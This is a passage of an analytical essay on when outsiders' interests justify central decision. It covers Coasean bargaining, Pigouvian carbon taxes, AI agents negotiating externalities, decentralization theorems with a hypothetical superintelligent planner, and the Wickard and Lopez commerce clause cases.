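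Forethought doubts that voluntary contracts could produce such an agreement. If a contract requires everyone to sign, a single refusal blocks it. If it requires only 90 per cent, each person can hope that enough others will sign without them. People might also make themselves stop caring about the goal to avoid being asked to pay for it. Forethought therefore favours spreading political power widely and having governments that can tax people to fund goods they vote for.

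The case for taxation depends on people's preferences. Forethought points out that people today seem to give a roughly fixed share of their resources to good causes, however much good a dollar does. Coordination would not change how much such people wanted to give. Humanity is also not always the best group to coordinate with. Someone who values benefits to their own nation 100 times as much as the shared goal would gain more from an agreement with a billion compatriots than from one with 10 billion people.

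The definition of a moral public good is also a problem, because it covers anything that many people want to exist for moral reasons. If enough people share Prude's views, a world in which nobody reads the book would qualify. Forethought itself warns that people might coordinate to punish wrongdoers excessively. Distinguishing concern for victims from disapproval therefore requires another test, such as who benefits and who bears the burden.

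| What outsiders want | Who else has an interest in it | Who bears the cost |
|---|---|---|
| To relieve distant poverty | The poor | The outsiders |
| To stop parents from beating their children | The children | The parents and whoever enforces the ban |
| To stop adults from reading a book | Nobody | The readers and whoever enforces the ban |

The nobles in Christiano's kingdom tax themselves, and the peasants are presumably glad of the money. A ban puts much of the burden on other people, so it needs a better justification than its supporters' preferences. The injury to the children can provide one. One way to tell the cases apart is to ask whether the outsiders would still object if everyone directly involved were an adult who had freely agreed, as Prude would object to the book.

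Outsiders could also offer to pay the parents to stop, as a neighbour might pay for a shorter bonfire. But this would treat the parents as if they had a right to be cruel, and it would give others a reason to threaten cruelty for money. Forethought raises the more general worry that a group able to act together on shared goals may also be easier to threaten with something all its members hate.

The children have the same claim to protection whether ten strangers or ten billion know about the beatings, though whether outsiders have the means to help may depend on how many of them care. Ten billion people who dislike a novel, by contrast, have no better case for banning it than Prude has alone.

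## Prices and bargains in place of central decision

Even when an effect on outsiders clearly counts, the person causing it may still be the right one to decide. If a lorry's fumes harm people on a street, its owner could pay them, or pay a tax equal to the harm, and still choose the route. Economists who favour such arrangements accept that outsiders have a claim, but think a price or a deal can meet it. An authority may have to set the price or enforce the deal, but it does not have to decide who drives where.

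### The confectioner and the doctor

A confectioner in Wigmore Street, London, had used a large mortar and pestle for more than sixty years. A doctor moved in behind him and, eight years later, built a consulting room against the confectioner's kitchen. The noise of the mortar made it impossible for the doctor to listen to patients' chests, and in 1879 a court ordered the confectioner to stop.

The economist Coase (1960) used the case in *The Problem of Social Cost* to argue that harm is reciprocal. The machinery harmed the doctor, but stopping it would harm the confectioner, and the noise would have disturbed nobody if the doctor had built his room elsewhere. Coase thought the question was which harm was more serious.

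This is a problem for the interdependence argument. The doctor and the confectioner affect each other, so if being affected gives the doctor a claim over the confectioner's machinery, it also gives the confectioner a claim over the doctor's demand for silence. Being affected therefore cannot determine who should give way.

Suppose the machinery earns the confectioner 60 a week, the noise costs the doctor 100 a week in lost fees, and the two can bargain at no cost. If the doctor has a right to quiet, the machinery stops, because the confectioner would pay at most 60 for permission and the doctor would want at least 100. If the confectioner has a right to make noise, the machinery still stops, because the doctor would pay up to 100 for silence and the confectioner would accept anything above 60. The table uses an assumed payment of 80.

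| Who holds the right | Machinery | Payment | Confectioner's weekly income | Doctor's weekly income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The doctor | Stops | None | 0 | 100 |
| The confectioner | Stops | Doctor pays 80 | 80 | 20 |

Their joint income is 100 either way. If the noise cost the doctor only 40, the machinery would run whoever held the right, but if the doctor held it, the confectioner would have to pay him. The court's decision therefore affects who pays, but not whether the machinery runs.

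Coase thought that real bargaining has costs. People have to find one another, negotiate, draw up a contract and check that the other side keeps to it. In the example, stopping the machinery produces a gain of 40. If the deal cost 50 to arrange, nobody would make it, and a confectioner with the right to make noise would keep running the machinery.

Bargaining between two neighbours probably costs much less than that. When smoke drifts over a whole city, the cost of bargaining could easily exceed any gain. Coase thought government regulation was most likely to help in such cases. He added that regulation also has costs, that officials come under political pressure, and that the best response is often to do nothing.

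### A tax equal to the harm

A tax doesn't require the polluter and the victims to negotiate. Followers of the English economist Arthur Pigou, whose tradition Coase was criticising, proposed taxing a harmful activity by an amount equal to the damage it does. A factory whose smoke does $100 of damage a year would pay $100 a year. If a filter costs $90 a year, the owner installs it, and if it costs $110, the owner pays the tax. The government doesn't need to know the price of filters or decide whether the factory should have one.

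Coase objected that the victims may be able to avoid the harm more cheaply. Suppose the filter costs $90, but the residents could move away or take precautions for $40. The tax then leads the factory to spend $50 more than is needed to avoid the harm. A tax of $40 would give the better result, but the government would need to know the residents' preferences in detail to set it, and Coase could not imagine how anyone would collect the data. The tax also gives newcomers no reason to consider that moving in raises the factory's bill.

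These objections are strongest when the victims live near a chimney and could live somewhere else. They are weaker for a global harm such as climate change, which people can adapt to but cannot escape by moving.

### A 20-kilometre drive

A petrol car emits roughly 4 kg of carbon dioxide on a 20 km drive. The gas spreads through the whole atmosphere, so the drive very slightly affects billions of people. This makes the decision to drive one of the strongest examples of an everyday choice that might belong to everyone.

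The social cost of carbon is the worldwide harm from one more tonne of emissions, expressed in money. *Database for the meta-analysis of the social cost of carbon (v2026.1)* (Tol, 2024) contains 14,884 estimates from 528 papers. Their average is about $112 per tonne of carbon dioxide, which makes the harm from the drive about 45 cents, or about six billionths of a cent for each person alive. Nobody would negotiate over so small a sum, but a fuel tax could easily collect the 45 cents.

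Other estimates are far higher. *The Macroeconomic Impact of Climate Change* (Bilal and Känzig, 2024) puts the figure above $1,200 because it finds that one degree of warming lowers world output by more than 20 per cent in the long run. *The Social Cost of Carbon* (Sukhoi, 2026) describes a study by a Stanford team under Marshall Burke that reached $1,013, even though it excluded all harm after 2100.

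| Estimate | Dollars per tonne of carbon dioxide | Charge for the drive |
|---|---|---|
| Most common range in Tol's database | 14 to 20 | 5 to 8 cents |
| Average in Tol's database | 112 | 45 cents |
| Burke's team | 1,013 | $4.05 |
| Bilal and Känzig | More than 1,200 | More than $4.80 |

The highest of these charges is at least sixty times the lowest. About 1 per cent of the estimates in the database show a net benefit from emissions.

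Researchers disagree about how much damage warming does, which damage to include, and how much weight to give people who live later. Good Morning America's *Damage to the ocean nearly doubles economic cost of climate change* (2026) describes a study in which including harm to the oceans raised the figure from $51 to $97 a tonne. Tol's *Meta-emulation* (2025) finds that raising the discount on later people's welfare by one percentage point a year lowers the median estimate by about $18 a tonne, or 7 cents for this drive. Near the top of the range, the same change lowers the estimate by about $90 a tonne. Tol thinks the published figures are too low, because most studies discount the future more heavily than the experts in two surveys recommend.

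The driver still decides whether to drive, whatever the charge. Suppose a woman would pay up to $3 to drive to her sister's house instead of taking the bus. She drives if the charge is 45 cents and takes the bus if it is $4.05, and no official has to judge whether visiting a sister is a good enough reason. Solomon Hsiang, a member of Burke's team, makes a similar comparison with household rubbish in the Stanford Doerr School of Sustainability's *Study links past emissions to trillions in future economic damages*. Households may not dump their rubbish wherever they like, so they pay someone to take it away, but they still decide what to throw out.

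But someone must set the charge, and that person has a good deal of power. A $400 charge would effectively ban the drive. Even an honest official has to choose a discount rate, which Sukhoi calls "an ethical and political choice". Someone also has to decide what to do with the revenue, since a tax does not by itself compensate anyone.

A single country has a reason to set the charge too low. Burke's team estimated that US emissions since 1990 had done $10.2 trillion of damage by 2020, about 29 per cent of it to the United States itself. If that share applied to the drive, a US government that counted only harm to Americans would charge about 13 cents instead of 45. This is a good argument for an international agreement on the charge.

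The argument is weaker if the harm is very large. If a tonne does $1,200 of harm, 29 per cent of that is still about $350, roughly three times the average worldwide estimate. Bilal and Känzig conclude that a large country such as the United States would gain by cutting its emissions even if no other country did. A small country would still bear too little of the harm to have much reason to act alone.

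### AI agents that bargain

Coasean bargaining fails in large groups because the transaction costs are too high. In *Coasean Bargaining at Scale*, Krier, who works on policy at Google DeepMind but writes in a personal capacity, expects AI to remove most of those costs. Krier accepts Greenwald and Stiglitz's finding that externalities are everywhere, but argues that central planners are badly placed to deal with them because they cannot know what each household cares about.

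In Krier's proposal, everyone has a personal AI agent that learns their preferences and makes deals for them. An agent might learn that its user tolerates loud music on a Saturday but not on a Sunday. The parents of a child with asthma could ask a high price for diesel lorries to enter their street but let a neighbour in labour through for free. A delivery company's agent would compare the lorry price with the cost of a detour.

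The same method would apply to much larger disputes. A billionaire who wanted a public beach for a private party would have to make an offer to everyone who would lose access. If a factory wanted to emit more fumes, the agents of 10,000 residents could form a coalition almost instantly and name a joint price.

Krier would keep the state as a "framework guarantor". It would define property rights, enforce contracts and punish crimes, so a delivery company that agreed to a fee and then refused to pay would end up in court. It would also forbid acts that could cause a catastrophe, because someone who wants to release a pathogen, for example, is not interested in bargaining.

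Krier's other exception is the starting entitlements. Agents can trade a right to make noise only after someone has decided who holds it. Krier regards this as a collective choice, which should begin from existing law and change through democratic politics. In the Justified Posteriors podcast interview *Seb Krier on AGI, the Coasean Singularity, and EDM*, he suggests keeping an 11 pm noise curfew but using it to change who holds the right. Before 11, a neighbour who wanted quiet would have to pay the host of a party to stop, and after 11 the host would have to pay the neighbour to continue.

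In *The Coasean Singularity* (2025), the economists Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues agree that AI agents could greatly reduce the costs of searching, negotiating and monitoring contracts, but they are less sure that markets would work better as a result. If applying for a job takes no effort, employers receive too many applications to read properly, so the agents create an externality of their own. Websites have a similar problem with automated visitors. Cloudflare, a company that manages web traffic, already lets site owners charge these visitors, a small corrective price of the kind Pigou's followers wanted.

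Companies might also respond to better shoppers by making prices harder to compare, and a shopping platform's own agent might steer customers towards whatever suits the platform. Agents may also misunderstand what people want. Shahidi and colleagues point out that someone selling a house cares mainly about price and speed, while a buyer may care about dozens of things. Putting a price on quiet or clean air seems more like the buyer's problem.

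Shahidi and colleagues leave superintelligence out of their analysis and treat the overall effect on welfare as an open empirical question. They expect the effect to depend on collective choices about agents, markets and regulation, which are also central decisions, though not about individual acts.

### The neighbour who holds out

Suppose a developer would gain 200,000 from a new building, and ten homeowners must all agree to it. Nine would accept 10,000 each, and the tenth, who would lose a view, would accept 40,000. Together they would accept 130,000, so a deal could leave everyone better off. But any homeowner could also demand most of the remaining 70,000, and if two try, the deal may collapse.

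Krier's solution is a bargaining club. Each owner privately enters the lowest sum they would accept, software combines these into a single take-it-or-leave-it offer, and everyone receives the same price. Krier argues that owners then do best by entering their true minimum, because overstating it could prevent the deal but would not increase what they receive.

A common price does not quite work if every owner has to agree. It would have to be at least 40,000 to satisfy the tenth owner, so the developer would need 400,000 and would abandon a worthwhile project. If the developer can afford more, the owner with the highest demand effectively sets the price and can gain by exaggerating. Paying each owner only what they asked for would reduce the total to 130,000, but then all ten would have a reason to exaggerate.

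Krier would also tax people on the prices they claim, an idea associated with the economist Arnold Harberger. At a rate of 1 per cent, an owner who demanded $10 million would owe $100,000 a year. That would discourage bluffing, but it would also penalise owners who really valued their homes that highly, and only the rich could afford the tax. A coalition that blocked a building would have to compensate everyone who lost out as a result, including people who would have paid lower rents if it had been built. This amounts to giving those people a right to the building before the bargaining starts.

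Krier says such institutions could be voluntary. But a holdout would be unlikely to agree to a tax on holdouts, so someone would have to impose it.

### Poor, absent and unwilling parties

Bargaining also favours people who can afford to refuse. Suppose a company could build a factory in either of two towns of 10,000 people. Residents of the rich town want $1,000 each to put up with the fumes, while those in the poor town need money and would accept $50. The company builds in the poor town and pays $500,000 instead of $10 million, even if the fumes would do the same damage in both towns. The poor town's residents might get a better price by bargaining together, but not if the company can go to another poor town instead.

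Krier concedes that a poor farmer might sell pollution rights cheaply because he needs cash, and proposes vouchers so that everyone can have an agent. Vouchers would give the farmer a better negotiator, but he would still need the cash. Krier also considers giving everyone a basic allowance to spend as they like, which would help the farmer more than vouchers if it were large enough.

The outcome of a bargain also depends on how capable the negotiator is. In the Justified Posteriors interview, Krier recalls a trial in which Anthropic employees had AI agents trade their possessions on their behalf. Those with the more capable model got better deals, and the others did not realise that theirs were worse. Krier guesses that this advantage will shrink as models improve.

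People who have not been born cannot bargain. According to Burke's team, a tonne of carbon dioxide emitted in 1990 did about $180 of damage by 2020 and will do another $1,840 by 2100. About 91 per cent of that harm comes after 2020, much of it to people who were not alive in 1990. An agent could represent them, but someone else would have to decide how much it could demand on their behalf, which is the same decision as choosing the discount rate for a carbon tax.

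Other people can bargain but refuse to. A community may believe that no sum could buy its burial ground. If a road through the site needs everyone's consent, that refusal blocks the road; otherwise, somebody has to put a value on the burial ground against the community's wishes. A tax on claimed prices would be especially harsh on such a community, because refusing every offer amounts to claiming an infinite price.

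Krier does not want to turn everything into a transaction, and thinks norms such as reciprocity and being a good neighbour are worth preserving. The essay proposes settling some questions, such as the character of a neighbourhood, by equal votes instead of payments, but it also gives a new building in a residential neighbourhood as an example of something to settle by payment. People who disagree about which method to use would have to choose one before they could use it to settle that disagreement.

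### What free bargaining leaves undecided

Even if bargaining cost nothing, people would still have to decide together who starts with each right, what nobody may sell, and who acts for those who cannot bargain. They could not settle the starting rights by trading because, as Coase notes, people can trade rights only after those rights have been defined.

Most of these decisions do not need a world authority. A town can choose the hour of its noise curfew, since nearly everyone who would pay or receive money under it lives there. The price of a tonne of carbon dioxide is harder to leave to each country, because most of the harm from setting it too low falls on other countries. Even if countries agreed on that price, drivers would still decide for themselves whether to make each trip.

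The difference between bargaining and central decision could disappear if one system represented everybody. Seth Benzell, a co-host of Justified Posteriors, compares this to "Managed Democracy" in the video game *Helldivers 2*, where citizens answer a questionnaire and an algorithm works out the best policy. Krier also dislikes this prospect, and expects many specialised agents from competing companies instead of a single system.

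If one superintelligence acted for both the confectioner and the doctor, it would know that the confectioner would accept 60 and the doctor would pay 100. Any payment in between would leave both better off than no deal, and the superintelligence would choose the amount.

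## Whether local choice survives a centre that can tailor its decisions

Oates's decentralization theorem favours local choice only over a centre that treats every town alike. A centre that could tailor its policies could do at least as well as the towns, and better wherever one town's choice affected another. Oates accepted this in a 1999 essay. Tommasi and Weinschelbaum (1999) report in *A Principal-Agent Building Block for the Study of Decentralization and Integration* that he conceded nothing would stop a benevolent planner with perfect information from setting the right amount for every jurisdiction.

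In the example of two districts that build parks, the first is four times as keen on them as the second, and k is the weight residents put on the other district's parks. When k is 0, local choice and a planner that can tailor its decisions both produce a total surplus of 8.02. The planner does better at any higher k. Its surplus is 7.30 when k is 0.1, compared with 7.14 under local choice, and 6.76 when k is 0.2, compared with 6.13.

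A benevolent superintelligence that knew everyone's tastes could tailor its decisions to each place, so Oates's theorem gives no reason to prefer local choice. Without spillovers, though, the theorem gives no reason to centralise the decision either.

Economists had other reasons to distrust the assumption of uniform provision. Lockwood (2005), in *Fiscal Decentralization*, calls it ad hoc, because theorists who assume a benevolent central government need it to explain why local government could ever do better. It is also untrue of real governments. Lockwood cites research that found that US congressional spending bills divide money for local projects unequally.

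Oates still doubted that a central government would tailor its policies well. It would struggle to learn what people in each place want, and even if it knew, political pressure for equal treatment would make it hard to provide more in some places than in others. A superintelligence might be able to learn what people want, but it would still face that pressure if it answered to voters who resented a neighbouring town getting a bigger park.

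### Two central legislatures

Besley and Coate dropped the assumption of uniform provision and asked what a central legislature would do if it could give each district a different amount. In their model, each district elects one representative, and everyone pays an equal share of the total cost.

In one version of their model, a minimum winning coalition, the smallest group able to pass a law, decides everything. With two districts, this is a single representative, chosen at random. According to Simpson, if the representative of district i holds power, that district gets 2mᵢ(1 − k)/p units of park and the other gets 2mᵢk/p, where mᵢ is district i's taste for parks and p is their price. The factor of 2 is there because district i pays only half the bill.

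With k = 0.2, the first district's representative would build 12.8 units at home and 3.2 in the second district. The second district's representative would build 0.8 units in the first district and 3.2 at home. The averages are 6.8 and 3.2, which are the ideal amounts. All the harm comes from the uncertainty over which representative decides, because the first district gains less from having 12.8 units instead of 6.8 than it loses from having 0.8.

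In the other version, the two representatives bargain and choose whatever maximizes their joint surplus. This would be ideal if they shared their voters' tastes, but voters have a reason to elect people who don't. With no spillover, each district pays half the cost of its own parks, so it elects someone who likes parks twice as much as its typical resident does, which economists call strategic delegation. The legislature then builds 16 units in one district and 4 in the other, instead of 8 and 2.

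When k is 0.2, the second district instead elects someone who cares nothing for parks, to hold down the bill it has to share. The first district still elects an enthusiast. The first district gets 12.8 units and the second gets 3.2.

| Spillover k | Local choice | Ideal tailored plan | Bargaining legislature | Coalition legislature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8.02 | 8.02 | 4.95 | No lower limit |
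| 0.1 | 7.14 | 7.30 | 5.51 | −1.25 |
| 0.2 | 6.13 | 6.76 | 5.06 | 1.63 |
| 0.3 | 4.96 | 6.39 | 4.94 | 2.99 |
| 0.4 | 3.59 | 6.17 | 4.83 | 3.66 |
| 0.5 | 1.93 | 6.09 | 4.79 | 3.86 |

The coalition's surplus has no lower limit at k = 0 because the losing district gets no parks, which is infinitely bad under the model's logarithm. Local choice beats the bargaining legislature until k reaches about 0.30 and the coalition until about 0.40, compared with about 0.20 for a uniform centre. It can also win when the districts have identical tastes and spillovers are small, which it never could against a uniform centre.

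In this version, the centre always does better than local choice once spillovers are large enough. In an earlier version, which Besley and Coate circulated in 1999, this need not hold if the districts differ. Suppose one district would like to spend 45 per cent of its income on public goods and the other only 1 per cent. Even if residents care equally about both districts' goods, local choice does slightly better than the coalition, because half the time the second district gives up 45 per cent of its income for things it hardly wants. Besley and Coate also could not prove that the bargaining legislature always does better at high spillovers, since it then builds as much as the keener district wants. But in their simulations, both legislatures eventually did better than local choice as spillovers grew.

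### A benevolent centre that cannot bind itself

*A theory of (de)centralization* (Klibanoff and Poitevin, 2022) keeps the centre benevolent but assumes that it doesn't know what people want and cannot make binding promises. In the model, one town can build something that harms another, such as a power station. A station of size q is worth θq − q²/2 to the first town and does γq of harm to the second, so the best size for the two towns combined is θ − γ. Only the first town knows θ, and only the second knows γ.

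If θ is 10 and γ is 4, the best size is 6, but the first town would like 10 and the second would like no station. The first therefore has a reason to exaggerate its benefit and the second to exaggerate its harm. The centre could discourage this by making towns pay to get their way. But payments have a small social cost in the model, and the towns can foresee that a benevolent centre would do more good by cancelling them once it had heard the truth.

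Suppose the centre knows only that θ is between 8 and 12 and γ is between 2 and 6, with every value equally likely. The best it can do is build a station of size 6, whatever the towns tell it. The average surplus is then 18, compared with 19.3 for a planner who knew both values.

Towns with enforceable rights can bargain and sign a contract. Bargaining reveals more of what they know, but each town also tries to gain an advantage over the other, so they may settle on the wrong size. Klibanoff and Poitevin find that the centre beats every form of bargaining they consider only if the externality is large and the localities are sufficiently alike. When it does, its best policy is uniform. Oates had to assume uniformity, but here it follows from the centre's ignorance and its inability to commit to a policy.

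Silva (2020), in *Should the government provide public goods if it cannot commit?*, objects that this comparison lets towns sign contracts with each other but not with the centre. Silva removes binding contracts from both sides and finds that a ruler's benevolence can make it harder to learn how much people value a public good. Suppose two villagers each value a bridge at either 4 or 6, and the bridge costs 8. A benevolent ruler will build it whatever they say, because together they value it at 8 or more. If the ruler also dislikes inequality, a villager who admits to valuing it at 6 will pay more, so both will say 4.

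Villagers who rely on voluntary payments can leave a bridge unbuilt even when they would all gain from it, and this option gives them more ways to reward honesty. For goods that people provide either in full or not at all, Silva proves that voluntary payments can achieve any result that a ruler who can tailor decisions can, as long as the result leaves nobody worse off.

### Which failures a superintelligence would share

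*Multiregulation and Development* (2013) relaxes the assumption of an ideal government in four steps, allowing for limited reasoning, private information, incomplete contracts and the influence of interest groups. Limited reasoning would presumably be much less of a problem for a superintelligence.

Private information could still defeat a centre that can tailor its decisions. A system that asked people what they wanted, treated their answers as true and maximised the total benefit they reported would produce the same result as Besley and Coate's bargaining legislature, where voters in effect misstate their tastes by electing someone unlike themselves. Better calculation would not remove the incentive to exaggerate. The system would have to learn people's wishes without asking, perhaps by watching how they live, or commit in advance to how it would use their answers.

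Silva asks who would enforce a ruler's contracts. If a superintelligence were more powerful than every court, nobody could force it to keep its word. Designers might be able to build one that kept its promises even when breaking them would do more good. People might then tell it the truth, but it would no longer simply be maximising welfare.

Whether a central system repeats the failures of coalitions depends on who controls it. If a majority controls it, it can neglect the losing district as thoroughly as any legislature could. A system that acts on its own judgement avoids this, but nobody can vote it out. Seabright's *Accountability and decentralisation in government* (1996) measures the drawback of centralisation by the reduced chance that one region's welfare will decide whether the government wins re-election. That chance is zero for every region if the government never faces an election.

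Tommasi and Weinschelbaum argue that citizens find it harder to control a single central agent, because a larger and more dispersed population has more trouble acting together. This could be a reason for local government even if every town wanted the same thing. People would also need to control a superintelligence, unless they had a way of knowing that it would remain benevolent.

### Local knowledge that can travel

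The economist Friedrich Hayek argued in 1945 that no central planner could gather everything people know about their own time and place. In *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025) argue that AI weakens this case in two ways. It can turn know-how that only local people had into data, and it can process far more data at once than a human head office can. They conclude that the best arrangement becomes more centralised.

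They model a company with a headquarters and N local managers, who decide how much to invest in skills such as learning their customers' tastes. A manager who owns the local shop invests more, because the investment will still pay if the manager falls out with headquarters. Central ownership weakens that incentive but allows coordination, which makes investment λ times as productive. If managers' knowledge cannot be transferred, local ownership is better. If it can be, and headquarters can handle K identical shops, central ownership is certain to be better when

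λ > (N/K)[1 + α(N + 1)/(N − 1)].

Here α is the productivity of a manager's investment without headquarters, as a share of its productivity with headquarters' help. Suppose there are 100 cafés and α is 0.2. If headquarters can handle only 20, coordination has to make investment about six times as productive to meet this condition. If it can handle all 100, a gain of about 20 per cent is enough.

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig give the example of Mrs. Fields Cookies, whose software in the 1980s told each shop when to mix dough and when to hand out free samples. A cookie company can soon tell from its sales whether the software was wrong, but a government trying to work out how much people value a park has no equally good check.

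Lockwood describes a little evidence on how well human officials respond to local needs. A study of Uganda and the Philippines found that local officials' priorities were related to those of households, but provincial officials' priorities were not. After a decentralising reform in Bolivia in 1994, public investment changed in ways that closely followed measures of local need. Better data might let a central authority respond as well as local officials do.

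Brynjolfsson and Hitzig name several conditions that would still favour decentralisation. People may remain better at handling rare cases and unusual tastes, which provide little data for AI to learn from. Some decisions cannot wait for a distant signal, so a rover on Mars has to act on its own. Contracts between machines will also be incomplete, and a local system may need the authority to deal with unforeseen events. The law may require human oversight, or people may prefer a human judge or pilot. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig expect such cases to make up a shrinking share of the economy as AI improves. Some of them would not give residents more control anyway, since a machine in the town hall can be as unresponsive to residents as one in the capital.

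*Testing Centralized and Polycentric Computational Planning* (2026) restates Hayek's point that the facts a planner needs never exist as a complete table, because tastes, techniques and opportunities change while the system is running. Faster computers don't solve this problem. People may find out what they want partly by choosing, and a town that never runs its own parks may forget how. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig themselves warn that centralisation could discourage people from investing in their skills. But a superintelligence could try different policies in different towns and learn from the results, so the need for experiments is not by itself a reason to put residents in charge of them.

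### Deciding for oneself

Suppose a superintelligence knew everything relevant, kept all its promises and set better hours for the street market than the town would. Residents could still object that the decision was theirs to make. Similarly, some people want a human judge even if a machine would pass fairer sentences, because they care about who decides as well as the result.

A planner could count this as one more benefit. Suppose the two districts together value choosing their own parks at 0.3, on the same scale as the surplus. The ideal plan produces 0.16 more surplus than local choice when k is 0.1, and 0.63 more when k is 0.2. The planner would let the districts decide in the first case and overrule them in the second. With no spillover, it would let them decide even if they valued the choice very little.

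If the districts have a right to decide, they keep the choice in both cases. The planner may advise them or offer them a grant, but it may not overrule them merely because the total would be higher.

The gap between these two views is likely to widen as the planner becomes more capable. The districts in the example know their own tastes perfectly, but real towns make mistakes. A planner that can foresee more of those mistakes can do more good by stepping in, while the value people put on choosing may stay the same. If that value is only a benefit to weigh against others, a capable enough planner might leave people very little to decide.

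The planner might also find easier ways to supply the benefit of local choice. If people value the feeling of having chosen, the planner could hold a vote whose result it had already arranged, but that would not satisfy a right to decide.

Klibanoff and Poitevin point out that, without further assumptions, anyone who only wants to maximise welfare will never prefer a system with rights to one without, because rights limit what the centre can do. They quote the economists De Long and Shleifer, who wrote that the subjects of absolute princes had only privileges, "which endure only as long as the prince wishes". A town that governs itself because a planner happens to calculate that this is best has a privilege in this sense.

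Treating self-government as a right leaves the districts with 0.63 less surplus when k is 0.2, and some of that loss falls on people who would have enjoyed the park next door. Few people would extend a town's right to choose its parks to a right to poison its neighbours' river, so someone still has to decide how far the right goes.

The right is also easier to defend for a person than for a town. A woman who chooses whom to marry makes that decision herself, but as one voter in a town of 10,000 she rarely decides the outcome, and the majority may overrule her. She still has a far larger share of the decision than she would among eight billion voters, and she has no share if a planner decides alone.

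## Whether tiny and remote effects count

Hardly anyone thinks a town should lose its right to govern itself because a parade delays a lorry bound for the next town. So somebody has to decide how large and how direct an outside effect must be before outsiders may step in. American judges have argued about this for more than a century, because the US Constitution gives Congress a list of powers, including the power to regulate commerce "among the several States", and leaves the rest to the states. The Supreme Court came to read this commerce clause as also covering local activities that substantially affect trade between states, which is in effect a spillover test with a size threshold.

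The judge Learned Hand described the problem in 1935, in a case about federal rules on hours and wages in New York's poultry slaughterhouses. He called industrial society "an elastic medium which transmits all tremors throughout its territory" and said the only question was their size. The Supreme Court quoted him sixty years later in *United States v. Lopez* (1995). Hand still thought the wage rules went too far. If Congress could set the wages of people who killed chickens, he saw no reason why it could not also set the rent of the building and the price of the knives.

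Until 1937, the Supreme Court mostly avoided measuring the size of an activity's effects by asking what kind of effects they were. Congress could regulate local activities that affected interstate trade directly, but not those that affected it indirectly. In a 1936 coal case, the justices wrote that this difference depended on how an effect came about and not on its size. Congress therefore could not regulate some activities with very large effects. In 1895, the Court had held that federal antitrust law did not apply to a combination with about 98 per cent of the country's sugar refining, because refining was manufacture and not commerce. From 1937, the Court treated the question as one of degree.

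### One farmer's wheat

In *Wickard v. Filburn* (1942), the Supreme Court applied the new approach to a small farm in Ohio. Roscoe Filburn kept dairy cattle and poultry and sowed winter wheat each autumn. He usually sold part of the crop, fed part to his animals, made some into flour for his household and kept the rest for seed. For 1941 the government allotted him 11.1 acres of wheat. He sowed 23, and the extra 11.9 acres produced 239 bushels. The penalty was 49 cents a bushel, or $117.11, and Filburn went to court instead of paying it.

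Federal officials limited the supply of wheat to keep its price up. Farmers in the programme got about $1.16 a bushel in 1941, while the world price was 40 cents. In a referendum that year, 81 per cent of the wheat farmers who voted supported the quotas. The penalty applied whether or not a farmer sold the extra wheat. Neither side stated exactly what Filburn meant to do with his. But the law covered wheat for use on the farm, so the justices had to decide whether Congress could regulate that too.

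Filburn argued that growing and consuming wheat on a farm were local activities, with at most an indirect effect on interstate trade. The Court unanimously disagreed. Justice Robert Jackson explained that home-grown wheat can lower the market price in two ways. A farmer with wheat in his barn may sell it when the price rises, which stops the price from rising further. If he never sells it, it still replaces wheat he would otherwise have bought. The amounts were large, since farmers' use of their own wheat varied by more than 20 per cent of average production.

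Filburn's 239 bushels could hardly have moved the national price. Jackson accepted that one farmer's contribution might be trivial, but held that this did not exempt him when his contribution, "taken together with that of many others similarly situated, is far from trivial".

Filburn's use of his own grain affected other wheat growers by lowering the price, so buyers mostly gained what growers lost. The growers' claim to $1.16 a bushel looks no better than an established baker's claim to last year's price for bread. Jackson answered that Congress should settle such conflicts of interest, and that the plan's wisdom and fairness were not for the Court to judge. Once the effect was large enough, the justices did not ask whether it gave anyone a good complaint.

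### How the choice of class decides the answer

Jackson's reasoning is an example of aggregation, judging a single act by the combined effect of all acts of its kind. Without aggregation, nobody would be responsible for harms that millions of people each add to slightly. Every driver could point out that one car's carbon dioxide makes no noticeable difference. But the result depends on which acts count as the same kind.

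Suppose a court treats any effect over a million bushels as substantial, and every farm that exceeds its quota does so by 239 bushels, as Filburn's did. The farm counts below are invented.

| Class of farms over their quota | Farms | Extra bushels | Substantial? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filburn's farm | 1 | 239 | No |
| His county | 100 | 23,900 | No |
| Ohio | 3,000 | 717,000 | No |
| The whole country | 50,000 | 11,950,000 | Yes |

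Filburn does the same thing in every row. If one act has an effect e and the threshold is T, any class of more than T/e such acts will pass, which here means 4,185 farms. A smaller e only means that the class has to be larger.

A legislature can also widen the class by adding different acts to it. In a separate opinion in Lopez, Justice Clarence Thomas supposed that guns near schools did not affect commerce enough for Congress to ban them, but that weapons in general did. Congress could then ban guns near schools by banning weapons in general. He complained that aggregation "has no stopping point" and that a single law regulating every aspect of human existence would apparently pass the test.

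Narrowing the class is just as easy. If judges considered each person's contribution alone, almost everyone could escape regulation by showing that theirs was tiny.

The trouble comes from having to give a yes-or-no answer. Filburn's penalty was 49 cents for each extra bushel, so officials could calculate what he owed without knowing how many other farmers had done the same. A fuel tax works the same way. But Congress either has the power to impose a penalty or doesn't, so the courts need a threshold, and whoever defines the class largely decides who is above it.

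Congress did exempt farms with no more than fifteen acres of wheat, a limit that stayed the same however the class was defined. But Congress chose that limit as a matter of policy, and the justices did not rely on it. Under their reasoning, Congress could have lowered it to a single acre.

### A gun at a school

A senior at a San Antonio high school took a concealed handgun and five bullets to school. Texas charged him under state law but dropped the case when federal agents charged him under a 1990 Act that banned guns within 1,000 feet of a school. He argued that Congress had no power to pass the Act.

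The government made two arguments that guns near schools substantially affect commerce. The first was that guns lead to violent crime, which makes people less willing to travel to dangerous places and has costs that insurance spreads across the country. The second was that guns disrupt teaching, which leaves the country with less productive workers. Both arguments are plausible as accounts of cause and effect.

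In Lopez, five of the nine justices rejected the government's arguments because of what else they would allow. If Congress could regulate anything that affected people's productivity, it could regulate marriage, divorce and child custody, and could write the curriculum for every primary school. Chief Justice William Rehnquist said that the Court would be "hard pressed to posit any activity" beyond the power of Congress. His reasoning is close to the interdependence argument in reverse. He took the conclusion to be so clearly wrong that the reasoning behind it must be wrong too, without denying that such activities affect everyone.

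The majority held that possessing a gun in a school zone is not an economic activity that could substantially affect interstate commerce if repeated elsewhere. The Act also did not require the gun to have any connection to interstate trade. Sikkenga writes in *US v. Lopez* that this was the first time in over fifty years that the Court had struck down a significant federal law under the commerce clause.

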